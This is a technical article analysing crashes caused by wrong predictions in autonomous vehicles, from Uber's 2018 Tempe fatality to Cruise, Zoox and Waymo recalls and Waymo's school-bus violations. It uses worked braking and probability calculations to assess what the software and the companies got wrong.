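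An attentive driver could probably have prevented the crash. Investigators who visited at the same hour found that the streetlights lit Herzberg's path well enough, although video from the car makes the road look very dark. From 194 metres away, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes standing with a bicycle near the central reservation. The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before the impact, and the NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

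The agency therefore gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor assessment of safety risks, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited, as further factors, Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The probable cause statement does not mention prediction, but the agency found separately that Uber had not adequately managed the known limits of its software, including the software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

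The agency uses this order because it expects software under development to make mistakes, so it asks what other protections could have prevented the harm. Uber had weakened several of them. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew in each car from two operators to one, partly to run more cars. It also had cameras pointed at the operators but rarely reviewed the footage.

The NTSB's own analysis supports an objection to putting the operator first among the causes. Her distraction was a personal choice, but Uber had good reason to expect that some operators would make it. Research across many industries shows that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures, and that they get worse as the system fails less often. The operator had completed the same loop 73 times in autonomous mode. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber had caught 18 operators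 breaking its phone rules, even though it checked infrequently.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash. It resumed in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph and with two operators in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor.

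The company also changed the rules that had failed in Tempe:

| Situation | At the time of the crash | From December 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| An object's class changes | The predictor drops its tracking history | The predictor keeps all its past positions |
| A pedestrian is away from a crosswalk | No explicit goal | Crossing the road is a possible goal |
| Emergency | One second without braking | Braking at once |
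| Collision is unavoidable | Alert and gradual slowdown | Hard braking to reduce the impact |
| Volvo's emergency braking | Off when Uber's software drives | On at all times |

To keep Volvo's system on, Uber moved its own radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on which braking command should take priority. Both obstacles to using the system in Tempe were therefore solvable. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, adds that Uber had planned some of its technical and operational changes before the crash.

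At the NTSB's request, Uber ran its September 2018 software on the sensor data from the crash. Uber reported that the new version classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and correctly predicted that she would cross. The car would then have begun braking more than 4 seconds before the impact and avoided her. However, Uber ran the test itself and already knew the crash in detail. Because the new version recognised her as a pedestrian, which the old one never did, the test does not show how much the new prediction rules would have helped if the software had kept changing its classification of her.

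Another developer later acquired Uber's self-driving unit. NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* still lists detecting hazards and predicting other road users' movements among the main weaknesses found in tests of automated cars.

### Rules and learned predictors

The rules did not cover a pedestrian who looked like a vehicle to the system and crossed mid-block. A learned predictor such as Motion Transformer has no table of goals, so it can give such a crossing some probability if people in its training recordings crossed away from crosswalks. As in the earlier left-turn example, even a small probability can make the planner wait.

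Researchers at Uber were already developing such models. *Predicting Motion of Vulnerable Road Users using High-Definition Maps and Efficient ConvNets* (Chou, Lin and colleagues, 2019) describes a network that uses an overhead picture of the map and the surroundings to predict how pedestrians and cyclists will move. Cui and Radosavljevic, two of the engineers behind Uber's 2018 network, also worked on this one. It made more accurate predictions than the methods the researchers compared it with.

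Learned predictors still depend on the class. In Motion Transformer, a pedestrian classed as a vehicle would get intention points derived from where vehicles go. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which a leading network predicted another car's path well until the car was labeled a pedestrian. The predicted positions then spread out so widely that the self-driving car's plan changed abruptly.

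Such errors are fairly common. Ivanovic and colleagues found that the car's classification changed for 2.1% of the road users it observed in 1,118 hours of recordings from the ride-hailing company Lyft. Most of these changes were between "unknown" and a known class, as Herzberg's were for over a second. Taking a majority vote over half a second corrected only 1 to 3% of the cases, because the wrong classes usually lasted longer.

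To fix this, they gave the predictor the probability of every class instead of only the most likely one. If an object is 50% likely to be a vehicle and 40% likely to be a pedestrian, the predictor then still allows for it to move like a pedestrian, and a small shift in those probabilities no longer changes the whole prediction. This made predictions more accurate when the class was uncertain, without making them worse overall. The method works only if the classifier's probabilities reflect its real uncertainty. In the Lyft data, the top class usually had a probability of more than 90%, even though an object's top class sometimes changed, so the researchers collected new recordings in Tokyo.

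A learned predictor can also lose a road user's history. In Tempe the software had Herzberg's past positions, but a rule prevented it from using them. In newer systems the more likely cause is a tracker that mistakes one person for another or loses someone behind a van. Xu and colleagues, who tested predictors without any tracking, note that most trackers score below 72 out of 100 for keeping identities consistent, but that nearly all predictors are still designed on the assumption that tracking is reliable.

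## Four crashes after wrong predictions, 2022 to 2025

In Tempe, Uber's software never recognised Elaine Herzberg as a pedestrian, but in four later cases driverless cars detected the vehicle they were about to collide with and predicted its movement wrongly. A Cruise car in 2022 and a Zoox car in 2025 wrongly predicted what another driver would do. In 2023, another Cruise car wrongly predicted the movement of a jointed bus, and two Waymo cars that of a pickup being towed. Nobody died, and most of the damage was minor. In each case the company filed a recall report in which it named a wrong prediction as the defect.

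### A Prius in the right-turn lane, San Francisco

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, won permission on 2 June 2022 to charge for late-night driverless rides in San Francisco, according to Claims Journal's *GM’s Cruise Recalls 80 Self-Driving Cars Due to Risk of Crash* (2022). The next day, one of its cars heading east on Geary Boulevard began to turn left into Spruce Street. It had a green light but no green arrow, so it had to find a gap in oncoming traffic. A Toyota Prius was coming the other way at about 40 mph in a 25 mph zone, in the rightmost lane, which was only for buses and right turns.

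According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2022), the software predicted that the Prius would turn right, also into Spruce Street, and cross in front of the Cruise car. A safety feature called the reflexive planner therefore braked hard, stopping the car partway through its turn to let the Prius go first. The Prius went straight and hit the Cruise car's right rear side. People in both cars received treatment for minor injuries, according to the AI Incident Database's *Report of a Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2022), a copy of Cruise's filing with California's motor vehicle department.

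Cruise's software braked immediately, which left the car stopped in the Prius's path, whereas Uber's software in Tempe had delayed braking for a second.

Cruise told NHTSA that the Prius's lane reasonably indicated a right turn. But the Prius's speed pointed the other way. The formula from the bent-road tests gives the highest speed at which a car can take a corner. For a corner with a radius of 10 metres, a plausible figure for a city junction, and the friction of good tyres on a good road,

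v = √(0.8 × 9.8 × 10) = 8.9 m/s

or about 20 mph. To slow from 40 mph to 20, a driver braking hard at 7 m/s² needs 17 metres, and one braking at a more normal 3 m/s² needs 40 metres. A Prius still doing 40 mph at 30 metres from the corner was therefore unlikely to be turning, whatever its lane.

Some made-up numbers show how much this could change the prediction. Suppose 95% of cars in that lane turn right. Of those that turn, 2% are still doing 40 mph at 30 metres from the corner, compared with 80% of those that go straight on. The probability that the Prius will turn is then

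0.95 × 0.02 / (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 32%

instead of 95%. Cruise did not publish the Prius's distance from the corner when the software made its prediction, or whether the Prius was slowing down.

### A car at a driveway, Las Vegas

On 8 April 2025, a robotaxi from Zoox, Amazon's self-driving company, was travelling with no passengers in the right-hand lane of a street in Las Vegas. A passenger car came out of a driveway on its right, apparently to cross the eastbound lanes and turn left to head west. The software predicted that the car would keep crossing the road, so the robotaxi slowed and steered right to pass behind it.

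The driver stopped to let the robotaxi go first, so the car stayed in the shoulder lane, where the robotaxi was now heading. The robotaxi braked hard but hit the car's front left corner. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025), Zoox called the software's prediction "inaccurately confident" and said the problem arose only above 40 mph.

The recall report lists no injuries, but Zoox's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2025), updated in June 2025, now includes the other driver's claim of neck, back and wrist pain. NHTSA's Standing General Order (SGO) requires companies to report such crashes.

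Uber's software had also planned to steer right in the last seconds before the crash, around a walking woman it predicted would stand still. Zoox's software made the opposite mistake and steered toward a space it predicted a moving car would leave.

Zoox said the contact was unavoidable, in a statement quoted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025), but that is true only of the last moment. Zoox's crash report lists a speed of 11 mph, or 4.9 m/s. If that was the speed at contact, the robotaxi needed only another 4.9² / 14 = 1.7 metres to stop, braking at 7 m/s². Braking hard a tenth or two of a second earlier would then have avoided the contact.

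### Planning for more than one path

Both cars inferred a driver's intention from the vehicle's position, either in a turn lane or at the mouth of a driveway. Position is good evidence, especially when combined with a lane map, but both cars then followed a plan that was safe only if the prediction was right. The Cruise car stopped where a Prius going straight would hit it, and the Zoox car steered towards where the other vehicle would be if its driver changed their mind and stopped.

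A planner that weighs several predicted paths calculates each option's expected penalty across all of them. The table shows this calculation for the Cruise car, using invented probabilities and the penalties from the earlier left-turn example, 1,000 for a collision and 1 for waiting for the next gap. Stopping halfway leads to a collision if the Prius goes straight, and finishing the turn leads to one if the Prius turns right.

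| Cruise car's plan | Planner assumes a right turn | 95% chance of a right turn | 32% chance of a right turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the junction, then stop halfway | 0 | 50 | 680 |
| Enter the junction and finish the turn | 1,000 | 950 | 320 |
| Wait before the oncoming lanes | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the planner uses only the most likely path, entering the junction and stopping halfway seems to carry no penalty, so there is no reason to wait. Once the planner includes a 5% chance that the Prius will go straight, waiting has a much lower penalty than entering, even though the most likely path is the same in both columns.

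Cruise argued that its car had to choose between two risks and took the one less likely to cause a serious collision. That is a fair description of the moment when the car braked, because it was already in the junction and could no longer wait. With a 32% chance that the other car would turn right, finishing the turn would have been better than stopping, with an expected harm of 320 against 680. But if the severe front-end collision that Cruise feared counts as three times as bad as a hit on the rear side, the expected harm of finishing the turn rises to 960, and stopping is better. The more avoidable mistake may have been starting the turn. Cruise concluded that its next software version would have chosen a different path and avoided the crash.

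Waiting whenever an oncoming driver might ignore the lane markings would bring back the freezing robot problem. Edging forward is again a cheap alternative.

The Zoox case shows what overconfidence does. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the robotaxi can either slow gently and steer right or brake hard in its own lane. Braking costs 3, for the discomfort and the risk that a following driver will run into the back of the car, and it works whether or not the other car pulls out. Steering right costs nothing if the car pulls out and 1,000 if it stops. If p is the predicted probability that the car will pull out, the expected penalties are:

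steer right: 1,000 × (1 − p)

brake in lane: 3

At p = 80%, steering has a cost of 200 and the planner brakes. Steering has the lower cost only when p is above 99.7%. A planner that weighed both paths this way would need an almost certain prediction to steer as the robotaxi did. Zoox's wording suggests that the prediction was that certain, but the planner may instead have ignored the less likely path, and the recall report doesn't include enough detail to tell which.

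Engineers would have trouble justifying such a high probability. To be reasonably sure that cars in this position stop less than 0.3% of the time, they would need about 1,000 recordings of similar cars, none of which stopped. Waymo's mean average precision would not expose the problem in one such scene, because the metric depends only on the order of the confidences.

The planner can also brake first and decide half a second later whether to steer right. At 40 mph, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² for half a second covers about 8 metres and slows to 32 mph. It then needs another 15 metres to stop, or 23 in all. A car that keeps its speed for that half second while it steers, then brakes just as hard, needs 32 metres in all. The Zoox car slowed while it steered, so the real difference was smaller. After half a second of braking, the planner has five new predictions and can still steer right if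 the other car has pulled out. This is contingency planning again, with a first step that is safe for both paths.

The other driver's choice also depended on the robotaxi, since the driver stopped to yield to it. A conditional prediction might have given a higher chance of yielding if the robotaxi stayed in its lane at close to 40 mph.

### A bus with its front hidden, San Francisco

On 23 March 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco came up behind a city bus that was pulling out of a stop into the car's lane. The bus was articulated, with two sections connected by a flexible joint. The car's sensors detected both sections at first, but as the bus moved into the lane, its rear section blocked the view of the front one. A few seconds later the bus braked.

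According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software treated the bus's hidden front section as still moving forward and predicted that the rear section would follow it. The planner therefore started braking too late. The car hit the back of the bus at about 10 mph, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Nobody was hurt.

The rear of a bus does follow the front, and this rule is useful when a bus turns a corner because the front shows where the rear will swing. The rule failed here because the software gave more weight to its estimate of the hidden section than to its measurements of the visible section, which the car was about to hit.

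If the bus brakes at 2 m/s² while the software predicts a steady speed, the predicted position of the rear bumper is 9 metres too far ahead after three seconds. A car that follows 9 metres behind at the bus's original speed, and doesn't brake, hits the bus at that moment at a relative speed of 6 m/s, or 13 mph. A constant-velocity prediction for the rear section alone, updated ten times a second, would have reflected the slowing within a few tenths of a second.

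A car can also guard against this kind of mistake by keeping enough distance to stop if the vehicle ahead brakes normally, whatever it predicts that vehicle will do. Cruise's 2022 filing describes a reflexive planner that brakes hard when a collision is close. Cruise did not explain in 2023 why the planner failed to stop the car before it hit the bus.

### A pickup on tow, Phoenix

On 11 December 2023 a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards. The truck was driving straight along the centre left-turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the travel lane to the right. A Waymo car came up behind in that lane and hit the pickup with its front left corner. The tow truck carried on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup in the same way.

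Waymo reported the two collisions, which happened two minutes apart, under the Standing General Order. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2024) covers the one at 10:25, when the car was southbound at a listed speed of 35 mph. Waymo's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2023) covers the one at 10:27, when the car was eastbound at 23 mph. Neither car had passengers and nobody was hurt. The relative speeds were low because the vehicles in each collision were moving in the same direction, but one vehicle was towed after the second collision.

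Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) traces the wrong prediction to a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the tow truck and the pickup. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) adds that the wheels on the pickup's rearmost axle were turned. Since the pickup was facing backwards, these were its front wheels.

This was very unusual because an ordinary trailer soon swings into line behind a truck driving straight. The angle between them shrinks by nearly two thirds each time the truck covers the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle. If that distance is 4 metres, an angle of 15 degrees falls below 1 degree within about 13 metres, which takes one second at 13 m/s (29 mph). But a trailer whose wheels are turned by 15 degrees settles at 15 degrees to the road and stays there, because its wheels roll straight down the road only at that angle.

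A predictor that expected the pickup to swing into line would have forecast that it was about to leave the Waymo car's lane. A predictor that expected the pickup to travel the way its body was pointing would have made a similar forecast, because its leading end was angled towards the centre lane. At 13 m/s and 15 degrees, that path would have taken the pickup 3.4 metres further left after one second, which is most of a lane's width. This explanation is likely but unconfirmed, because Waymo did not publish the predicted path.

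The car would also have repeated either forecast every tenth of a second, each time predicting that the pickup was about to clear the lane, but the pickup never did. The pickup's past positions showed it moving steadily straight ahead, so the constant-velocity model would have predicted its path correctly.

### The fixes and the recalls

All four remedies were software updates, which the companies had installed before they filed the recall reports. The times in the table run from the day of the crash.

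| Crash | Recall | Updated software on the road | Recall report filed | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise and the Prius, June 2022 | 22E-072 | 33 days | 84 days | 80 |
| Cruise and the bus, March 2023 | 23E-029 | 2 days | 11 days | 300 |
| Waymo and the pickup, December 2023 | 24E-013 | 9 to 32 days | 67 days | 444 |
| Zoox and the passenger car, April 2025 | 25E-029 | 8 to 9 days | 23 days | 270 |

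The number of vehicles reflects how many ran the software, not how dangerous the defect was.

The companies ran their services differently while they worked on fixes. In 2022, Cruise stopped its cars from making unprotected left turns and shrank the area where they drove, then gradually brought the turns back after the update. Zoox halted all its driverless cars, then restarted them on slower roads two days later, after simulations showed that the problem occurred only above 40 mph. Waymo kept its ride service running and finished updating its cars a month after the collisions. Keeping the service running was less risky than it may sound if pickups towed at a fixed angle are as uncommon as Waymo believes.

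Cruise filed its 2022 report reluctantly, writing that it had agreed to a recall out of deference to NHTSA, which had suggested one as the right way to inform the public. NHTSA had already opened a special crash investigation, its first involving a Cruise car out of 45 since 2016, according to Carrier Management (2022).

### How rare the failures were

Cruise reported one such crash in more than 123,560 driverless left turns. Because this is a single event, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 22,000 turns to one in 4.9 million (the 95% range). If 1,000 cars each made 20 unprotected left turns a day, a rate of one in 123,560 would mean a crash about every six days.

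The total is also the wrong figure for judging the predictor, because in nearly all of those turns no car was speeding towards the junction in a turn lane and about to go straight on. The useful figure would be how often the software handled that situation correctly, but Cruise did not give it.

Vogt made a similar argument about the bus. He wrote that Cruise's cars met such buses every day, had driven more than a million driverless miles and had never had this kind of collision before. But Cruise had introduced the fault in a software release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before that date could not have revealed it. Vogt also called the bus's behaviour reasonable and predictable. Buses routinely pull out of stops and brake again, and the rear of an articulated bus often hides its front from a car directly behind. But a bus rarely brakes within a few seconds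 of its front going out of view, as this one did.

Waymo's claim is more convincing, because few tow trucks pull a pickup backwards with its wheels turned, and Waymo had driven more than 10 million driverless miles by February 2024. But two collisions within minutes suggest that the software failed almost every time it met this scene. Two cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake, where two human drivers might not, so a rare scene that stays on the road can cause several crashes in a row. In its two accounts, Waymo mentions no warning from the first car to the rest of the fleet.

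Other evidence casts some doubt on Cruise's description of the Prius crash as a singular event. In December 2022 NHTSA opened an inquiry into reports of Cruise cars braking inappropriately hard or getting stuck, which it closed with a further recall, 24E-067. A reader's comment on the roboticist Rodney Brooks's blog describes a 2023 crash in which an empty Cruise car stopped in the middle of a junction because another car was approaching fast. Neither shows that the same fault came back, because the inquiry covered hard braking in general and the comment is a second-hand account.

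None of this means that these fleets crash more often than human drivers do, which only fleet-wide crash rates can show.

### Whether the other driver was at fault

San Francisco police found the Prius driver most at fault, for speeding in a right-turn-only lane. That settles the legal question, but not whether the Cruise car should have predicted that the Prius would go straight. Abdel Madjid and colleagues list turning from the wrong lane among the behaviours that a predictor has to allow for, and going straight from a turn lane is much the same. The Cruise car could also measure the Prius's speed, which made a right turn less likely.

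Cruise also blames the Prius driver in its California filing, but that is the company's own account, as Jalopnik's *NHTSA Investigating California Crash Involving Cruise Self-Driving Taxi* points out. According to Cruise's recall report, the Prius moved out of the turn lane after the Cruise car braked, so the driver may have swerved to get past the stopped car. If so, the hard braking helped cause the movement that the software failed to predict. Neither filing includes the Prius driver's version.

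Waymo stressed that the tow truck was pulling the pickup improperly and driving straight in a turn lane. Both points are true, but the pickup was in plain view, moving steadily, and partly in the Waymo car's lane. A human driver who hit it from behind would probably bear some of the blame.

Zoox did not accuse the other driver of breaking any rule, but it described the driver's approach inconsistently. In its public statement, Zoox wrote that the car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane, while in the recall report it described the defect as involving vehicles that edge forward and then stop. Claims Journal (2025) also quotes a description of a vehicle that slowly approaches and stops. A driver who comes out fast probably intends to pull out, while one who creeps forward is often just looking for a gap. If the recall report is right, the software assigned very high confidence to its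 prediction even though the car's movement warranted doubt.

Cruise blamed only its own software for the bus crash.

### What the recall reports leave out

The NTSB's account of the Tempe crash gives Uber's classifications and predicted paths at intervals of a few tenths of a second. None of the four recall reports has that kind of detail, including how many paths the predictor produced for the other vehicle or what probability it gave each one. An outsider therefore can't tell whether Cruise's software gave the Prius a 5% chance of going straight or none at all. If it gave 5%, the planner used the prediction badly, but if it gave none, the predictor was at fault and a planner that weighed every path would not have helped.

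The companies also don't reveal whether the predictions came from a learned network or from written rules. Cruise's explanation of the bus crash sounds like a written rule about joined sections, but a network trained on many articulated buses could have learned the same behavior. Zoox does not explain why 40 mph was the limit. The predictor may have been overconfident only at higher speeds, perhaps because it had fewer examples of them, or it may have made the same mistake on slower streets, where the car had time to recover. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its recall report and gave a short explanation in a blog post.

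The companies also gave few details about their fixes. Cruise wrote that its 2022 update improved prediction "in various ways". Zoox tested its update in simulation and on cars with drivers, and Cruise tested its bus fix before releasing it, but neither published the results. A change that lowers a predictor's confidence about what cars at driveways will do could also make the robotaxi brake more often for drivers who weren't going to pull out. No company reported whether its fix did this.

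All of this evidence comes from companies with an interest in how the crashes are described. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) criticises how Cruise handled the aftermath of an October 2023 crash in which one of its robotaxis dragged a pedestrian underneath it. That is a reason to treat Cruise's earlier accounts with some care, although the police findings support part of what it wrote about the Prius. Cruise has since stopped operating, and NHTSA notes that none of its software is on public roads, so further driving cannot show whether its two fixes worked.

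## Waymo cars near schools

Near a school, the road user who matters most may be a child hidden behind a parked van, whom the car's sensors have not detected yet. The child has no tracking history, so predictors like Motion Transformer and MotionLM produce no path for them, and a planner that considers only predicted paths treats the space behind the van as empty. In the four crashes that led to recalls over wrong predictions, by contrast, the car's sensors had detected the other vehicle.

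Drivers often can't see whether a child is about to walk out in front of a stopped school bus. Texas law therefore requires them to stop, and stay stopped, for a school bus that is showing its flashing red lights or stop arms, whether or not they see a child. From September 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly broke rules of this kind in Atlanta and Austin. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a girl who had run out between queued cars.

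### Stopped buses in Atlanta and Austin

NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025 after a media report about a school bus in Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street on the bus's right on 22 September. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended across its front. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had likely happened before.

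Austin's school district had much better evidence, because cameras on its buses film passing vehicles. In a letter quoted by The Robot Report, the district said it had counted 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including one while a student was still in the road. By late January the count was 23, according to Education Week (2026). Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The two totals are hard to compare, since Atlanta's reports depended on someone seeing the car. Nobody has reported an injury in these incidents.

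### A wrong prediction about the bus

Waymo explained the problem in its recall report, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. The feature began causing the problem after a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions and reached most of the fleet in mid-September. After the release, when a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the road.

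The likely sequence is that the new predictor predicted the bus would pull out, the planner calculated that the car was blocking that path, and the rule about priority vehicles then took priority over the rule about stop arms. This is an inference based only on Waymo's filing, because Waymo did not publish the predicted paths and neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has yet determined a cause.

After the update, the car no longer prioritises clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out. By Waymo's description, this reorders two rules and leaves the prediction itself unchanged. That is a sensible fix, because the car should then stay stopped even when its prediction about the bus is wrong. The update also changed the cars' behaviour around school buses in other ways, which Waymo did not list.

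Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and finished updating all 3,067 vehicles on 17 November, 56 days later. It filed the recall report on 10 December. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, the last on 14 November, while it was still updating the fleet.

After Waymo told the Austin school district about software updates, the district reported five more incidents in November, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of those cars may not have had the update yet. The district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools during pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman, a specialist in self-driving car safety, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars until it had a working fix.

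### The remote assistant who answered "No"

On the morning of 12 January 2026, eight weeks after the update, another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. The bus was heading west on East Oltorf Street, which has no central divider, and had stopped to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and both stop arms were out. The empty Waymo car, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

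Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane next to it. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. The car behind it followed.

The car had stopped correctly in this case and moved because a human assistant gave it a wrong answer, so the recall does not explain what happened. The software can reject an assistant's suggestion, but here it did not. The NTSB has not said what pictures the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong.

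Some invented numbers show how the software could treat such an answer with more caution. Suppose the car's cameras make it 90% likely that the signals are active, and assistants wrongly answer "No" for 2% of buses with active signals and correctly answer "No" for 98% of the others. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is still

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 16%

A "No" from a second assistant would cut it to 0.4% if the two made mistakes independently, but they might not, since both would see the same pictures. Waiting for the second answer would take a few seconds, and the car was already stopped.

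NHTSA had asked about this procedure a month earlier, in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed. It also asked for video of each incident, along with the car's planned path and the predicted paths of other road users, which the earlier recall reports did not include.

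### NHTSA's query into the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall remedy had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified in its earlier investigation happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the update was complete. NHTSA kept the total confidential in its summary, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo responded that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

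These facts show that the update did not end the illegal passes, but they are weaker evidence of how much it reduced them. The faulty software had been on most cars for only about nine weeks before the update was complete, so even a fix that worked fairly well could leave a majority of the incidents in the much longer period afterwards. Waymo's own statement makes such a reduction less likely. If the incidents stopped in March along with the citations, those after the update happened within about 12 school weeks, and the weekly rate fell by roughly a quarter at most. This estimate is uncertain because incidents may have continued after the citations stopped, and the number of cars on the road also changed.

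The later incidents may also have other causes, as the one on 12 January did. NHTSA's query covers both the adequacy of the fix and the causes of the later incidents, and it could lead to another recall.

Waymo said in December 2025 that the update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, but Koopman roughly estimates that the cars broke the law perhaps ten times as often. Human drivers do break it, and five did so while one bus was stopped on East Oltorf Street. A comparison requires the number of stopped buses the cars encountered as well as the number they passed. NHTSA requested the number encountered for every vehicle.

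### The crash in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the facts established so far in the other case, which involved no school bus. At about 8:30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school, turned left into 24th Street and drove north with nobody inside. Five vehicles were queuing in the oncoming lane. A 9-year-old girl got out of the last one on the side away from the Waymo car, went round the front of her vehicle and ran across the road from behind a Chevrolet Suburban, a large SUV.

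The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She had come from its left, so she had already crossed most of the car's width. She fell, got up and walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended only about 12 metres before the point of impact. The NTSB has not said whether the car kept to 15 mph in the zone and then sped up, or drove through the zone too fast. The first is possible because accelerating gently from 15 to 17 mph takes about 6 metres.

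NHTSA opened its own investigation five days after the crash. It is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, and whether Waymo's cars keep to posted limits in school zones. The opening document, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and places the girl behind a double-parked SUV. The NTSB later described a queue at a stop sign instead, but in both accounts a stationary SUV hid her.

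### Waymo's comparison with a modelled driver

Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB has confirmed the 17 mph figure but has not published an impact speed.

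Koopman infers that Waymo used NIEON, its model of a driver who is not impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Waymo's *Benchmarking AV safety* (2022) presents this driver as an ideal, so the model should react faster than an average driver. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman accepts that such models are useful, but objects that they start only when the child becomes visible and ignore whether the driver should already have slowed down. He instead compares the car with a careful and competent driver, who would expect children to run out between vehicles at drop-off time.

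Waymo's two figures are enough to estimate how much slowing down would have helped. Take braking at 7 m/s², as in the earlier examples. The car must have started braking 3.6 metres before the point of impact to slow from 17 to 6 mph, and the modelled driver would have started 0.3 seconds later. The table applies the same starting point and the same 0.3 seconds to lower speeds:

| Speed when the child appears | Waymo's car | Modelled attentive driver |
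|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | Hits her at 6 mph | Hits her at 14 mph |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.4 m short | Hits her at 11 mph |
| 12 mph | Stops 1.6 m short | Hits her at 2 mph |
| 10 mph | Stops 2.2 m short | Stops 0.8 m short |

As Waymo claims, the car's quicker reaction made a large difference at 17 mph. But even with slower reactions, a human driver who had already slowed to 10 mph would not have hit her, which supports Koopman's argument. If the Waymo car had been going 15 mph, the limit a few metres earlier, it might just have stopped in time. That margin is too small to rely on, because the estimate uses Waymo's rounded speeds and assumes constant braking.

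The table does not show what most drivers would have done on that street. Some might have slowed to 10 mph, and others might have driven at the 25 mph limit. Waymo's car was driving 8 mph below the limit, but it isn't known whether the reason was the school, the queue or the turn it had just made. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser at NHTSA, wants Waymo to release its video, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026).

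### Predicting someone the car cannot see

A car can allow for hidden people by first working out which places its sensors don't cover. A lidar pulse stops at the first surface it hits, so everything behind that surface is hidden. Software can take the roads and pavements on the lane map, remove the areas the sensors currently cover, and treat the rest as places where someone might be.

A gap between two queued vehicles is nearly all hidden until the car is beside it. If the gap is w metres wide, the sensors are b metres to the side of the queue, and the gap begins D metres ahead, the car can see into the gap to a depth of at most

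depth = w × b / D

If the gap in the queue is 2 metres wide and the sensors are 2.5 metres from the queue, they can see half a metre into the gap from 10 metres away and one metre into it from 5 metres away. Sensors on the roof can see over a low car but not over a large SUV. The car would therefore detect a running child only at about the moment she left the gap.

The next step is to place an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of each hidden area and assume that they will run out at the worst moment. If the side of the car is g metres from the queue and the child runs at speed u, she reaches the car's path after g/u seconds. To be sure of not driving into her, the car has to be stationary by then. With a delay of r seconds before full braking and a deceleration of a, its speed can be at most

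v = a × (g/u − r)

If the side of the car is 1.5 metres from the queue, the child runs at 3 m/s and the delay is 0.2 seconds, the limit is 7 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 2.1 m/s, or about 5 mph. If the car moves over to leave 3 metres, the limit rises to 12.5 mph.

The same assumptions give the room that the car needs at a particular speed:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Time to stop | How far the child runs in that time |
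|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mph | 5.6 m | 1.3 s | 3.9 m |
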